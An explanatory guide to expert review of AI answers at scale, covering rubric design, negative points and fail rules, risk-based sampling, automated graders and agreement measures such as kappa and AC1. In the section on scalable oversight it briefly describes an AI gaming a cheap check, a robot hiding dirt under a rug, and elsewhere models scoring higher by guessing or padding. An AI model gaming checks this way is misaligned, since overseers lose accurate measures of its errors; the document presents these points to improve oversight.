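# Expert review of AI outputs at scale: rubrics, calibrated reviewer panels and risk-based sampling

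## What expert review of AI answers has to achieve

In expert review of AI outputs, qualified people such as physicians, lawyers or accountants judge a language model's answers against an agreed standard. An organisation whose patients, clients or staff use the model needs this review to stop harmful mistakes before anyone acts on them and to find out how common those mistakes are. Expert time limits how much of either it can do, because the model writes far faster than a specialist can read.

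An *answer* here means one output of a language model, such as a reply to a patient's question, a contract summary or a draft tax memo. A *serious error* is a fault that could cause real harm if someone acted on the answer. In a contract summary, a misspelt street name is usually harmless, but a missing termination deadline is a serious error even if every sentence in the summary is true. Reviewers work from a *rubric*, a written set of criteria with scoring rules, so that these judgments don't depend on who is reading. One criterion might be "states the termination deadline".

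### More answers than anyone can read

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people recruited online to research 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models and decide whether each was accurate. Participants checked about 25 sentences an hour and judged 75.1% of them correctly. They were not experts, and the scoring counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong judgement, so the accuracy figure slightly understates how well they did. At 25 sentences an hour, a 20-sentence answer takes 48 minutes to check, and 500 such answers take 400 hours, or a full working week for ten people. A specialist has less to look up and may go faster, but costs more per hour.

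Cheaper, non-expert reviewers cannot simply replace experts. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of evaluation methods, argues that in clinical safety, non-experts cannot reliably identify subtle but dangerous errors, while experts are expensive, hard to scale and still prone to disagree with one another.

Many errors are subtle because a model that lacks a fact will often supply a wrong one instead of declining to answer. The best current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis of factual recall in fields that include health, law and business. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm reports the share that it answered wrongly, as opposed to partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, put that share at 59%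 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The share varies widely among other leading models. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures give the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, and about 5 in 100 of all its responses were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the top scorer, answered 79% correctly. The test's net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, and Fable's net score of 67 implies that about 12 in 100 of its responses were wrong. Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than twice as many wrong answers, because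 it declined less often.

These results do not transfer directly to a working service, because the firm removed questions that models had begun to answer easily, and a service's users ask a different mix. The figure also changes quickly between releases, so an organisation that changes models cannot apply last quarter's error rate to the new one. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and two months later the next Astra was back up at 59%. Artificial Analysis (2025) partly blames how evaluators grade models. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, a model scores best by attempting every question.

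Expert review also has to catch missing facts as well as wrong ones. In the same November tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-and-answer task for coding agents. Artificial Analysis found that the score fell because the model left out key facts more often. Checking an answer sentence by sentence doesn't reveal these omissions.

### Two aims that pull apart

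Take a service that gives 10,000 answers a week, of which 200 contain serious errors. Its experts can review 500 a week. That limit, whether one counts it in answers or in hours, is the *review budget*. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and in real life nobody knows the 200 in advance.)

Suppose the service draws its 500 answers at random. They make up 5% of the week's output, so on average they contain 10 of the 200 errors, and between about 4 and 16 in most weeks. The other 190 or so reach users. Doubling the number of answers reviewed would catch about 20 errors, and to catch half of the errors, the experts would have to read half of the answers. These figures assume that experts notice every error in the answers they read. If they miss one in five, they will catch an average of 8 errors a week instead of 10.

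The same 500 answers measure the error rate fairly well. Ten errors in 500 is 2%, which is the true rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. That range is wide, but it rules out both a dozen serious errors a week and a thousand, which is mostly what a manager needs to know when deciding whether to keep the service running.

Now suppose the service uses a program to choose which answers experts review. The program screens all 10,000 answers and flags 500, including 100 of the 200 serious errors. A check's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers it catches, here 50%. Experts who read the flagged answers find 100 errors, compared with 10 in the random draw, for the same hours of work.

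The service cannot work out its overall error rate from these reviews alone. A fifth of the reviewed answers were wrong, but 20% is ten times the true rate. Dividing the 100 errors by all 10,000 answers gives 1%, which is half the true rate. The experts saw none of the 9,500 answers that the screening program passed over. Those answers might contain another 100 serious errors or another 1,000, and the review results would be the same. Trends are unreliable too, because if engineers improve the screening program, the share of errors among reviewed answers rises even though the model has not changed.

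The aims also differ in timing. Catching an error only helps if the expert reviews the answer before the user acts on it, so the service has to hold suspect answers back, or at least reach the user quickly. An estimate of the error rate can wait until the following week. Missed errors also matter less for the estimate. If experts are known to miss one error in five, an analyst can adjust the estimated rate upwards with little loss, but that adjustment doesn't help a client who received bad advice.

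*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a work on the risks of very capable AI, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that limited but expensive oversight will probably be enough to prevent harm in the average case but can still leave rare failures that do significant damage. A random sample of 500 has the same weakness, because it describes the average well but misses most of the rare cases. The paper proposes handing much of the checking to a cheaper AI system, which is less accurate on each case but can cover vastly more of them. If that system is a language model that applies a rubric to answers, it is called an *automated grader* (much of the literature calls it an LLM judge).

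A service can use the same review budget to catch bad answers and estimate its overall error rate. It can spend most of the budget on suspect answers and the remainder on a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because flagged answers alone can't show how often the service is wrong overall. If the service also records each answer's chance of being selected, an analyst can later weight the reviewed answers to represent the whole week.

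### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

AI researchers file problems of this kind under *scalable oversight*, and they use the term for two different things.

The older meaning concerns quantity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced it with the example of a cleaning robot. Ideally, one would train the robot on how happy its owner would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training run. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from quick checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which it can cheat by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposed stretching a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few thorough inspections with many calls to an imperfect substitute. The robot could request inspections where they would teach it most, or a random subset of cases could be inspected. Reviewing a week's answers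 is a different job from training a robot, but the structure is closely similar, with expert review corresponding to the thorough inspection and the automated grader to the check for visible dirt.

The newer meaning concerns ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. No system in 2022 broadly outperformed people, so the paper proposes studying the problem with tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided lay people and the AI both fail. In its first experiment, on two question-answering tests, participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided.

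Both meanings remained in use, often together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states that human supervision scales badly when an AI agent works faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise attributes the problem to the cost of involving people and the difficulty of judging complex output. Jain and colleagues explain that some researchers coined "amplified oversight" for the problem of reviewers' ability alone, because the ambiguity had become a nuisance.

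A rough test of which problem an organisation has is to give a good expert one answer, every source and as much time as they want. If the expert reaches the right verdict, the problem is quantity, and the remedy is to choose well which answers get this kind of review. If the expert still cannot judge the answer, reviewing more answers will not help.

Expert review at scale is mostly the first kind of problem, but it runs into the second whenever the model is more likely to be right than the person checking it. That already happens in ordinary fact-checking. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, an AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, against 75.1% for the average participant and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several participants. The correct labels came from a group of high-quality human raters, so better reviewers could still settle the question,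 and the sensible response in that case is to recruit and train reviewers more carefully. This may not hold for every field or every future model.

Quantity is probably the more urgent of the two problems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds what experts can understand. As evidence, they cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher they quote describes asking a second copy of the model to read the first copy's output, though people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. The second copy is acting as an automated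 grader, and whether that is safe depends on whether anyone has compared its verdicts with an expert's.

Bodkin and colleagues add that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. This seems fair as a statement about AI safety research, but other fields have worked on the components for much longer. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* draws on psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities and judgements, and on the statistics of diagnostic tests, where the reference standard is often wrong. Its central claim is that human evaluation is a measuring system that somebody has to design, validate and monitor, and that the right design depends on the stakes, the type of task, the evaluators available, the purpose and the volume. The framework is a proposal, but including purpose makes sense because the choice between catching errors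 and counting them changes nearly every later decision.

### The procedure in outline

Experts in the field first write the rubric, and several of them independently score the same answers to check whether they interpret it the same way. This has to come first because if one reviewer would count 120 serious errors in the week's answers and another 300, neither catching 100 errors nor estimating an error rate of 2% means very much. The organisation next trains a panel of reviewers on answers with settled scores, and keeps checking the reviewers after that. Software screens the whole week's output for statements that the cited sources do not support. Each answer's chance of going to an expert depends on the results of that screen and on how bad an error would be. Reviewers may have AI help while they read, provided its form does not tempt them to defer to it. An automated grader can score the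 answers that no expert reads, once experts have compared its scores with their own. An analyst then estimates the error rate for all 10,000 answers from the few hundred that experts read. The organisation keeps the rubric, the scores and the sampling records so that an outside team could repeat the review.

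## Writing a rubric that experts can apply

Two lawyers can both give a contract summary 6 out of 10, one because she dislikes the style and the other because he noticed a missing deadline. With a rubric, they score style and deadlines separately, which also shows an engineer what to fix. Much of the published experience with rubrics for AI answers comes from medicine. The scoring arithmetic also works in law or finance, but the findings about cost and pass marks may not apply there.

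### HealthBench and its scoring rule

The usual reference point is HealthBench, a test of how language models handle health questions, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. 262 physicians across 60 countries helped build it, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public re-implementation. The test has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer, and physicians wrote criteria for every conversation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and notes that models generated most of the conversations.

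The conversations fall into seven themes. Global health and responding under uncertainty make up a little over a fifth each, and emergency referrals about a tenth. Each criterion is also labelled by the skill it tests: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), awareness of context (16%), quality of communication (8%) or following instructions (4%). Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many and describe critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, such as giving an emergency referral early and clearly. At least one of these appears in 3,671 conversations.

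A criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes a fault, so an answer that "meets" it loses points. An automated grader usually applies the criteria, and the score for one answer is:

score = points from all the criteria the answer meets ÷ total positive points available

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) evaluate their own company's medical assistant. In one example, a clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's joint is still bleeding after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for saying in the first sentence or two to call for emergency help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for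 help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −12%.

The two criteria about emergency help form a three-step scale. Early advice earns 10 points, late advice earns 0 and no advice earns −10. A rubric can score timing or degree this way while reviewers answer only yes or no.

Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores for individual answers to zero before averaging. Inspect Evals keeps those negative scores and applies the zero floor only to the final average. If one answer scores −12% and another 68%, the first method gives an average of 34% and the second gives 28%. An organisation looking for serious errors should keep the negative scores, because a floor on each answer gives a dangerous answer the same score as an empty one.

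### One rubric for everything, or one per question

A general rubric might include "states every deadline correctly". A rubric for one contract can include "gives 30 September as the last day for notice", which a reviewer can check in seconds. The drawback is the work of writing a rubric for each contract.

ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, has 30 criteria for each case. Physicians took 8 to 16 hours to write each case and its rubric, and other physicians took 2 to 4 hours to check them. At the low end of both ranges, writing and checking rubrics for the 500 answers that the service in the earlier example reviews each week would take 5,000 hours. A working service would need less time because its users supply the cases, but even a tenth of that time would be 500 hours a week before anyone scored an answer.

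General criteria take less work than case-specific ones but are easier to satisfy. Across 11 models, Zheng and colleagues found that answers met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across cases, such as suitable disclaimers and clear communication, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of a particular case. Every model showed this gap. A service that used only general criteria would probably overestimate its model.

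Some rubrics fall between the general and the case-specific. *Health-SCORE* (2026) took the HealthBench criteria for one theme, health data tasks, used software to group those with similar meanings, and distilled the groups into 29 reusable criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the groupings, about a tenth, and the paper reports 95% agreement. A working service would naturally write one rubric for each type of question. A contract service could have one for termination questions and another for liability caps, each with a blank for the correct date or amount, which the reviewer fills in from the contract before reading the answer. It can save fully case-specific rubrics for its *anchor answers*, a fixed set of answers with settled scores that reviewers re-score later to check for drift.

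### Wording the criteria

An overall rating is quick and lets an expert react to something the criteria don't list, but it helps little when two experts disagree. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench for clinicians' questions, uses both an overall rating and a rubric. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide summary of the paper, explains that the physician who created each conversation wrote a rubric for it and also gave a rating from 1 to 7. That arrangement seems sensible for a service too. The yes/no criteria produce the score, and a low overall rating for an answer that passed them all is a sign that the rubric has missed something.

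Each criterion should cover one thing. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models on laboratory reports. To meet the "evidence matching" criteria, an answer had to both state the rule that applied to the patient and name a source for it. The models averaged 0.165 out of 1 on those criteria, but 0.366 on applying the evidence to the patient. Many answers probably used the right rule without naming a source, since it would be odd if models could apply rules they couldn't identify. Scoring the rule and the source separately would have shown how many answers did this.

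General rubrics need a "not applicable" option. For example, a rubric for contract termination might give 7 points for stating the notice deadline, 5 for saying that notice must be in writing and 3 for mentioning the exit fee. If a contract has no exit fee, those 3 points should come out of the total, so that an answer with the other two facts scores 12/12 instead of 12/15. The rubric should specify when the option applies, or reviewers will use it to avoid awkward decisions.

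"Cannot judge" means that the criterion applies but the reviewer lacks the document or the specialist knowledge to decide. The answer should then go to someone who can. Automatically converting these responses to "not met" is risky in a rubric with negative criteria, because "not met" there means that the fault is absent, and the answer would be cleared of an error that nobody had checked for. Zheng and colleagues use "not met" when their automated grader returns an unreadable verdict, which is the cautious choice in their rubric because every criterion describes something desirable.

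Even a short criterion leaves doubtful cases. For example, reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether an answer "states the termination deadline" if it says that notice is due 90 days before the contract renews but leaves the client to work out the date. The panel should decide such a case once and record the ruling next to the criterion, with the answer that prompted it. When Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the same answers, the cases with low agreement often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left an emergency threshold, a limit on a drug or a follow-up plan implicit. The most useful worked examples are therefore answers that hint at the required fact, since reviewers learn little from obvious passes and failures.

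### Points, weights and the error that points can hide

Negative points distinguish an empty answer from a harmful one. If a rubric instead gives credit for "avoids recommending an unapproved drug", an empty answer earns that credit.

Weights reflect how much each fact matters to the person who will act on the answer. HealthBench allows any whole-number weight up to 10, though physicians probably can't reliably tell a 6 from a 7. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a lung cancer benchmark, sorts desirable content into three tiers: must have, should have and nice to have. A service starting from scratch should probably use tiers, because most experts will quickly agree on which tier a deadline belongs in.

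The larger problem is that good points can offset a dangerous mistake, whatever the weights. The termination rubric, with its +7, +5 and +3, could include a criterion worth −8 for telling the client that the contract lapses by itself when it in fact renews for another year. An answer that gives the deadline and the written-notice rule, leaves out the fee and says that the contract lapses would then score (7 + 5 − 8) / 15 = 4/15, or 27%, and anyone looking through the results would notice such a low score.

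Suppose the model makes the same mistake in a full memo on the contract, for which the rubric offers 60 positive points. The memo earns 55 and loses 8, so it scores 47/60, or 78%. That score seems decent, but a client who believes the memo still misses the deadline and pays for another year. The mistake lowered the score by 53 percentage points under the short rubric and 13 under the long one, only because the memo had more to get right.

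A bigger penalty doesn't help much. At −10, the most HealthBench allows, the memo would still score 75%. The penalty would have to exceed 25 points to bring the score below 50%, and someone would have to raise it again whenever the rubric grew.

The fix is a separate rule that fails any answer with a serious error, however many points it earns elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues give no points to an answer that contains any safety-critical error on their list. Chen and colleagues fail any answer with an error at the highest of their four harm levels. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with patient records, is stricter. An agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint, and the 100 cases have 670 checkpoints in total, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent finished a job, but it is less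 useful for finding serious errors, because a harmless omission and a dangerous order both count as a failure.

Setting the score to zero also loses information, since a zero could mean a useless answer or an excellent one with a single dangerous sentence. It is better to report both the share of answers that fail and the average score. A manager needs to know the failure rate, which an average can hide. For example, in the laboratory-report cases of Zhao and colleagues, the ten models averaged 0.955 on avoiding critical errors. Each case listed about two such errors, so if the penalties were of similar size and the errors rarely occurred together, roughly 9 answers in 100 contained a critical error.

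The panel has to decide in advance which faults trigger the rule. The four harm levels in GAPS are a good starting point:

- an irrelevant response, which wastes time
- a mistake that does not change the recommendation
- a plausible but inferior recommendation, such as a second-choice treatment where the first choice is clearly indicated
- a dangerous recommendation, such as a drug that the patient must not take.

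The last level always counts as a serious error. Some faults at the level above it probably should too, because an inferior cancer treatment can seriously harm a patient. The list should also include omissions, such as a missing termination deadline. Since nobody can foresee every dangerous mistake, the rubric needs one open criterion, "contains any other error that could cause real harm", with space for the reviewer to describe the error. If several reviewers describe the same error, it gets its own criterion in the next version.

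### Long answers score higher

Rubrics mostly give points for including specific content, so a longer answer has more chances to score. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same cases. Median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other, and both models' scores rose with length.

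HealthBench Professional is meant to correct for this. Its 525 tasks were chosen from 15,079 candidates, and 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, a second checked them for realism, difficulty and quality, and a final round of adjudication resolved any remaining ambiguities. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. The benchmark's scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

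Criteria still carry −10 to +10 points, but the final score depends on length as well. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

The length correction subtracts 1.47 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters an answer runs above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. *MeditronFO* (2026) applied it to the original HealthBench results of a model that had been given extra medical training by its developers. The training raised the score by 10.0 points but also lengthened the average answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After the correction, the gain was 4.6 points, so more than half of the original gain was associated with the extra length.

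The adjustment is crude because it deducts as much per character for a necessary warning as for padding. It also deducts as many points for about 4,500 surplus characters as the long memo lost for its false statement about the contract, which was 13. For comparing models, it makes sense to publish both the raw and the adjusted scores. A service can deal with padding more directly, for instance with a small negative criterion for material that the user did not need. The service should keep length out of the fail rule.

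### What counts as a good score

A score of 50% on these rubrics would be good for a human expert. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with matching specialties, unlimited time and internet access wrote answers that scored 43.7 out of 100. In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria. On the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 13%. A rubric lists everything that a good answer might contain, and a competent professional replying to a colleague leaves much of it out.

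A pass mark therefore has to come from somewhere other than the rubric's total, and Zheng and colleagues took theirs from physicians. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and an independent group scored them against the same 30 yes/no criteria. The average was 10.19 criteria met, so the benchmark gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. Above that point credit rises steadily:

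credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or zero if that is negative

An answer that meets 9 criteria gets no credit, one that meets 10 gets 5% and one that meets 20 gets 52%. The threshold penalises answers that meet a few easy criteria without addressing the case. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11 models, met 52.1% of the criteria on average but earned 32.9% of the credit.

The choice of 10 is questionable because the physicians' median was 9, so at least half of their own answers would have earned nothing. Either those answers were inadequate, or the rubric requires things that good doctors don't write down. The first explanation is possible because most of the physicians in the pool that wrote and scored the answers were residents, who are still in specialist training. An organisation that copies the method should read some of the expert answers just below its pass mark and decide whether it would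 have withheld them from a client.

The threshold does not replace the rule on serious errors either, because all 30 criteria count equally and none carries a penalty. An answer can meet 20 of them and still recommend a dangerous dose. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Who should write the criteria

The fixed number of 30 criteria came from a trial batch in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. With too few criteria, the physicians missed core content, and with too many, they spread the score over minor details. HealthBench has a median of 11, so 30 is not a general rule, but the trial suggests that a panel should draft criteria for a few real questions before settling on a format.

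Because expert time is expensive, several projects have models draft the rubrics. Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, did this for 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 criteria on the questions a doctor should ask. One model proposes criteria from medical guidelines, a second scores them, and a third revises those that score too low or miss a required warning sign. Three experts then vote independently to keep or delete each criterion and suggest changes to its wording. A criterion needs two votes to be kept. Finally, the project merges duplicates and incorporates the experts' suggestions.

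Voting quickly removes criteria that are irrelevant or wrong, but it is much worse at catching missing ones. An expert who reads a plausible list of twelve questions may not notice that a thirteenth is missing, and the procedure has no separate step for adding one. A two-to-one vote can also delete a criterion whose importance only one specialist on the panel understands. Two precautions would help and take little effort. One expert could write down the must-have criteria before seeing the model's draft, and the panel could discuss, rather than delete, any criterion about a possible serious error that gets a single "keep" vote.

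Models are also useful for editing. In PhysicianBench, 11 physicians reviewed and commented on the tasks, and a model turned their comments into specific edits. The physicians then saw the text before and after each edit and approved or rejected the edit, giving reasons. This process keeps experts in control of the content without having to write the edits themselves, and it leaves a record of why each change was made.

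Lay users can also contribute to the rubric, though less than experts. A client can't tell whether a deadline is correct, but can say whether the summary made clear what to do next, which is hard for a lawyer who already knows the answer to judge. A service could ask a few users what they did after reading an answer and base its communication criteria on their misunderstandings, but experts should still decide what is dangerous.

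### Whether every criterion needs a source

Chen and colleagues object to expert-written rubrics altogether because they consider writing them by hand subjective and hard to scale. The concern about subjectivity has some merit. If a criterion rests on one physician's habits, the rubric doesn't show it, and a model that follows a published guideline could lose points for disagreeing with that physician.

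GAPS takes its criteria from documents instead. The project started with a leading American guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer, followed its references back three steps and froze the resulting collection. An AI agent then searched the collection, prioritized stronger kinds of evidence and wrote criteria with citations, so anyone who doubts a criterion can look up its source. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

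Many real questions are not covered by any guideline. GAPS drops a generated patient case when it finds no adequate evidence for the decision, and only 7 of its 92 questions concern decisions that the evidence partly supports. A typical example is how to manage a lung nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy, which no guideline addresses directly. Models did worst on these questions. GPT-5 averaged 0.72 on factual questions but 0.45 on these seven, where the other four models scored below 0.35. Seven questions is a very small sample, but the result is in the expected direction. A rubric limited to what guidelines cover would leave out the cases in which users most need an expert to check the answer.

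Zhao and colleagues have a better arrangement, in which physicians write the criteria and must link each one that makes a medical claim to a passage in a specific version of a document. Software checks the link and labels the criterion as verified, short of evidence, or backed by evidence that doesn't apply to the patient, and the physicians decide how to respond. Checking whether the evidence applies is valuable because a genuine citation can still support the wrong conclusion, for instance if the patient is pregnant and the trial excluded pregnant women.

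A service can also allow criteria with no source, provided they carry the label "panel judgment", the names of the experts and a sentence of reasoning. Reviewers then know which criteria a new guideline could overturn and which depend on the panel's judgment. Sourcing is easier in contract work, where most criteria come from a numbered clause in the contract. Reviewers can still disagree when a criterion has a source. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly.

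### Version numbers

Rubrics change as guidelines are replaced and reviewers find gaps, so a score means little unless readers know which version of the rubric produced it. The scoring method can also vary. The two ways of handling negative scores are both called HealthBench, but they give different averages for the same answers.

A rubric score also depends on how much of the conversation the model received. In 115 of the 525 HealthBench Professional cases, the user sends a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), a company's test of its own medical system, found that a standard testing script passed on only the last message, although the rubric covered the whole conversation. With the system and rubric unchanged, supplying the full conversation raised the score from 61.0 to 66.0 under one automated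 grader and from 52.2 to 58.5 under another.

The rubric's version number should cover the criteria and their points, the list of serious errors, the scoring formula, the worked examples, the edition of each source, and the material given to the model and the reviewer. When any of these changes, reviewers re-score the anchor answers under the new version. If the average on those fixed answers moves from 70% to 64%, a similar fall in the week's results probably comes from the rubric, not the model.

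## Testing whether experts agree and why they differ

A new rubric needs a pilot before anyone relies on it. Several experts independently use it to score the same answers, and an analyst compares their scores.

Reviewers in a pilot should work alone, without knowing which model wrote an answer, and give a verdict on every criterion. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, checked its rubrics by having two of three senior financial experts label each item independently and the third settle their disagreements.

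The choice of answers matters as much as the number. In the invented service from earlier, 100 answers drawn at random would include only about two with a serious error, which is too few to show whether reviewers recognise one. A pilot should therefore include plenty of answers that someone already suspects are faulty, or good answers with faults planted in them. Three reviewers scoring 100 answers would use 300 of the service's 500 weekly reviews, but a rubric that two experts read differently will waste far more.

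### Five measures of agreement

Suppose two reviewers each pass or fail the same 100 answers. Both pass 90, both fail 2, and they split on the other 8, with each reviewer alone in failing 4. The simplest measure is raw agreement:

raw agreement = answers with the same verdict ÷ answers scored = 92 ÷ 100 = 0.92

This looks excellent, but each reviewer passed 94 of the 100 answers. Two people who passed 94% of answers at random, without reading any, would still agree about 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

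kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that the first and second reviewers passed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example, chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so kappa is 0.033 ÷ 0.113, or about 0.29.

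If the 92 shared verdicts had been 46 passes and 46 fails, kappa would have been 0.84 with the same number of disagreements. When one verdict is rare, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high, which statisticians call the prevalence problem.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For two verdicts, it is:

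chance agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the average share of answers that the reviewers passed. In the example this gives 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, this version of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, which keeps AC1 high when raw agreement is high.

The same 100 answers therefore give a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. For finding serious errors, kappa is mostly the better measure, although many writers treat its low value as a defect and AC1 as the cure. Kappa is much more sensitive to whether reviewers fail the same answers, while AC1 mainly reflects the easy passes. Suppose the reviewers both pass 92 answers and split on the other 8, so they never fail the same one. Raw agreement is still 0.92 and AC1 is still 0.91, but kappa falls to −0.04. *Observer agreement paradoxes in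 2x2 tables* reports the same pattern in its most lopsided scenario, where kappa was negative and AC1 stayed very close to raw agreement.

The share of one reviewer's "fails" that the other confirms is often more useful than either, because a manager will understand the problem at once. In the original example, each reviewer failed six answers and the other agreed on two of them, so only one "fail" in three was confirmed.

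Pilots often have more than two reviewers, gaps in the data or scores on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha copes with all of these:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

On an ordered scale, Krippendorff's alpha can treat ratings of 1 and 4 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) sets out the full calculation and offers a free tool for it. In the example, alpha is also about 0.29, so, like kappa, it is sensitive to rare verdicts.

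The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores such as rubric totals. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than between reviewers. It has several versions, including "absolute agreement" and "consistency". If one reviewer always scores ten points lower than another, this lowers the absolute agreement ICC but not the consistency ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a clear gap between them reveals a systematic difference between reviewers, such as in strictness.

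| Measure | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any verdicts, two reviewers | High whenever one verdict dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two reviewers | Unstable when one verdict is rare |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories, two or more reviewers | Can hide total disagreement about rare failures |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale, any number of reviewers, missing scores | Doesn't separate strictness from random error |
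| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, preferably three or more reviewers | Means little unless the report names the version |

Ordinary correlation, though papers often report it, does not belong in this table because it doesn't measure whether graders give the same scores. If one grader always scored 20 points higher than another, their correlation would be 1. *FrontierFinance* (2026), another financial benchmark, gives a correlation of 0.986 between its graders as evidence of consistency.

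### What to report, and why no cut-off works

The usual labels for kappa come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything above that "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is satisfactory and 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions.

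These thresholds are hard to defend for a rubric. Kappa depends on how common failures are, so a service could raise it by putting more bad answers into the pilot. In *AgenticFinBench*, experts agreed on 86% of the criteria that describe desirable content, less than the 92% in the example above, yet their kappa was 0.73. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.5, so "met" and "not met" were probably about equally common. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6, the financial rubric would pass and the one in the example would fail, largely because of the mix of answers each was tested on.

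Small pilots also measure agreement imprecisely. For the kappa of 0.29, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, because the result depends almost entirely on the ten answers that at least one reviewer failed. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists looked for errors in clinical notes that GPT-3.5, an old model, had rewritten for patients. On the subset that all three coded, alpha was 0.64, about 0.03 below the conventional minimum, which means very little on a small set of notes. The team sensibly reported the figure and settled the discrepancies by discussion.

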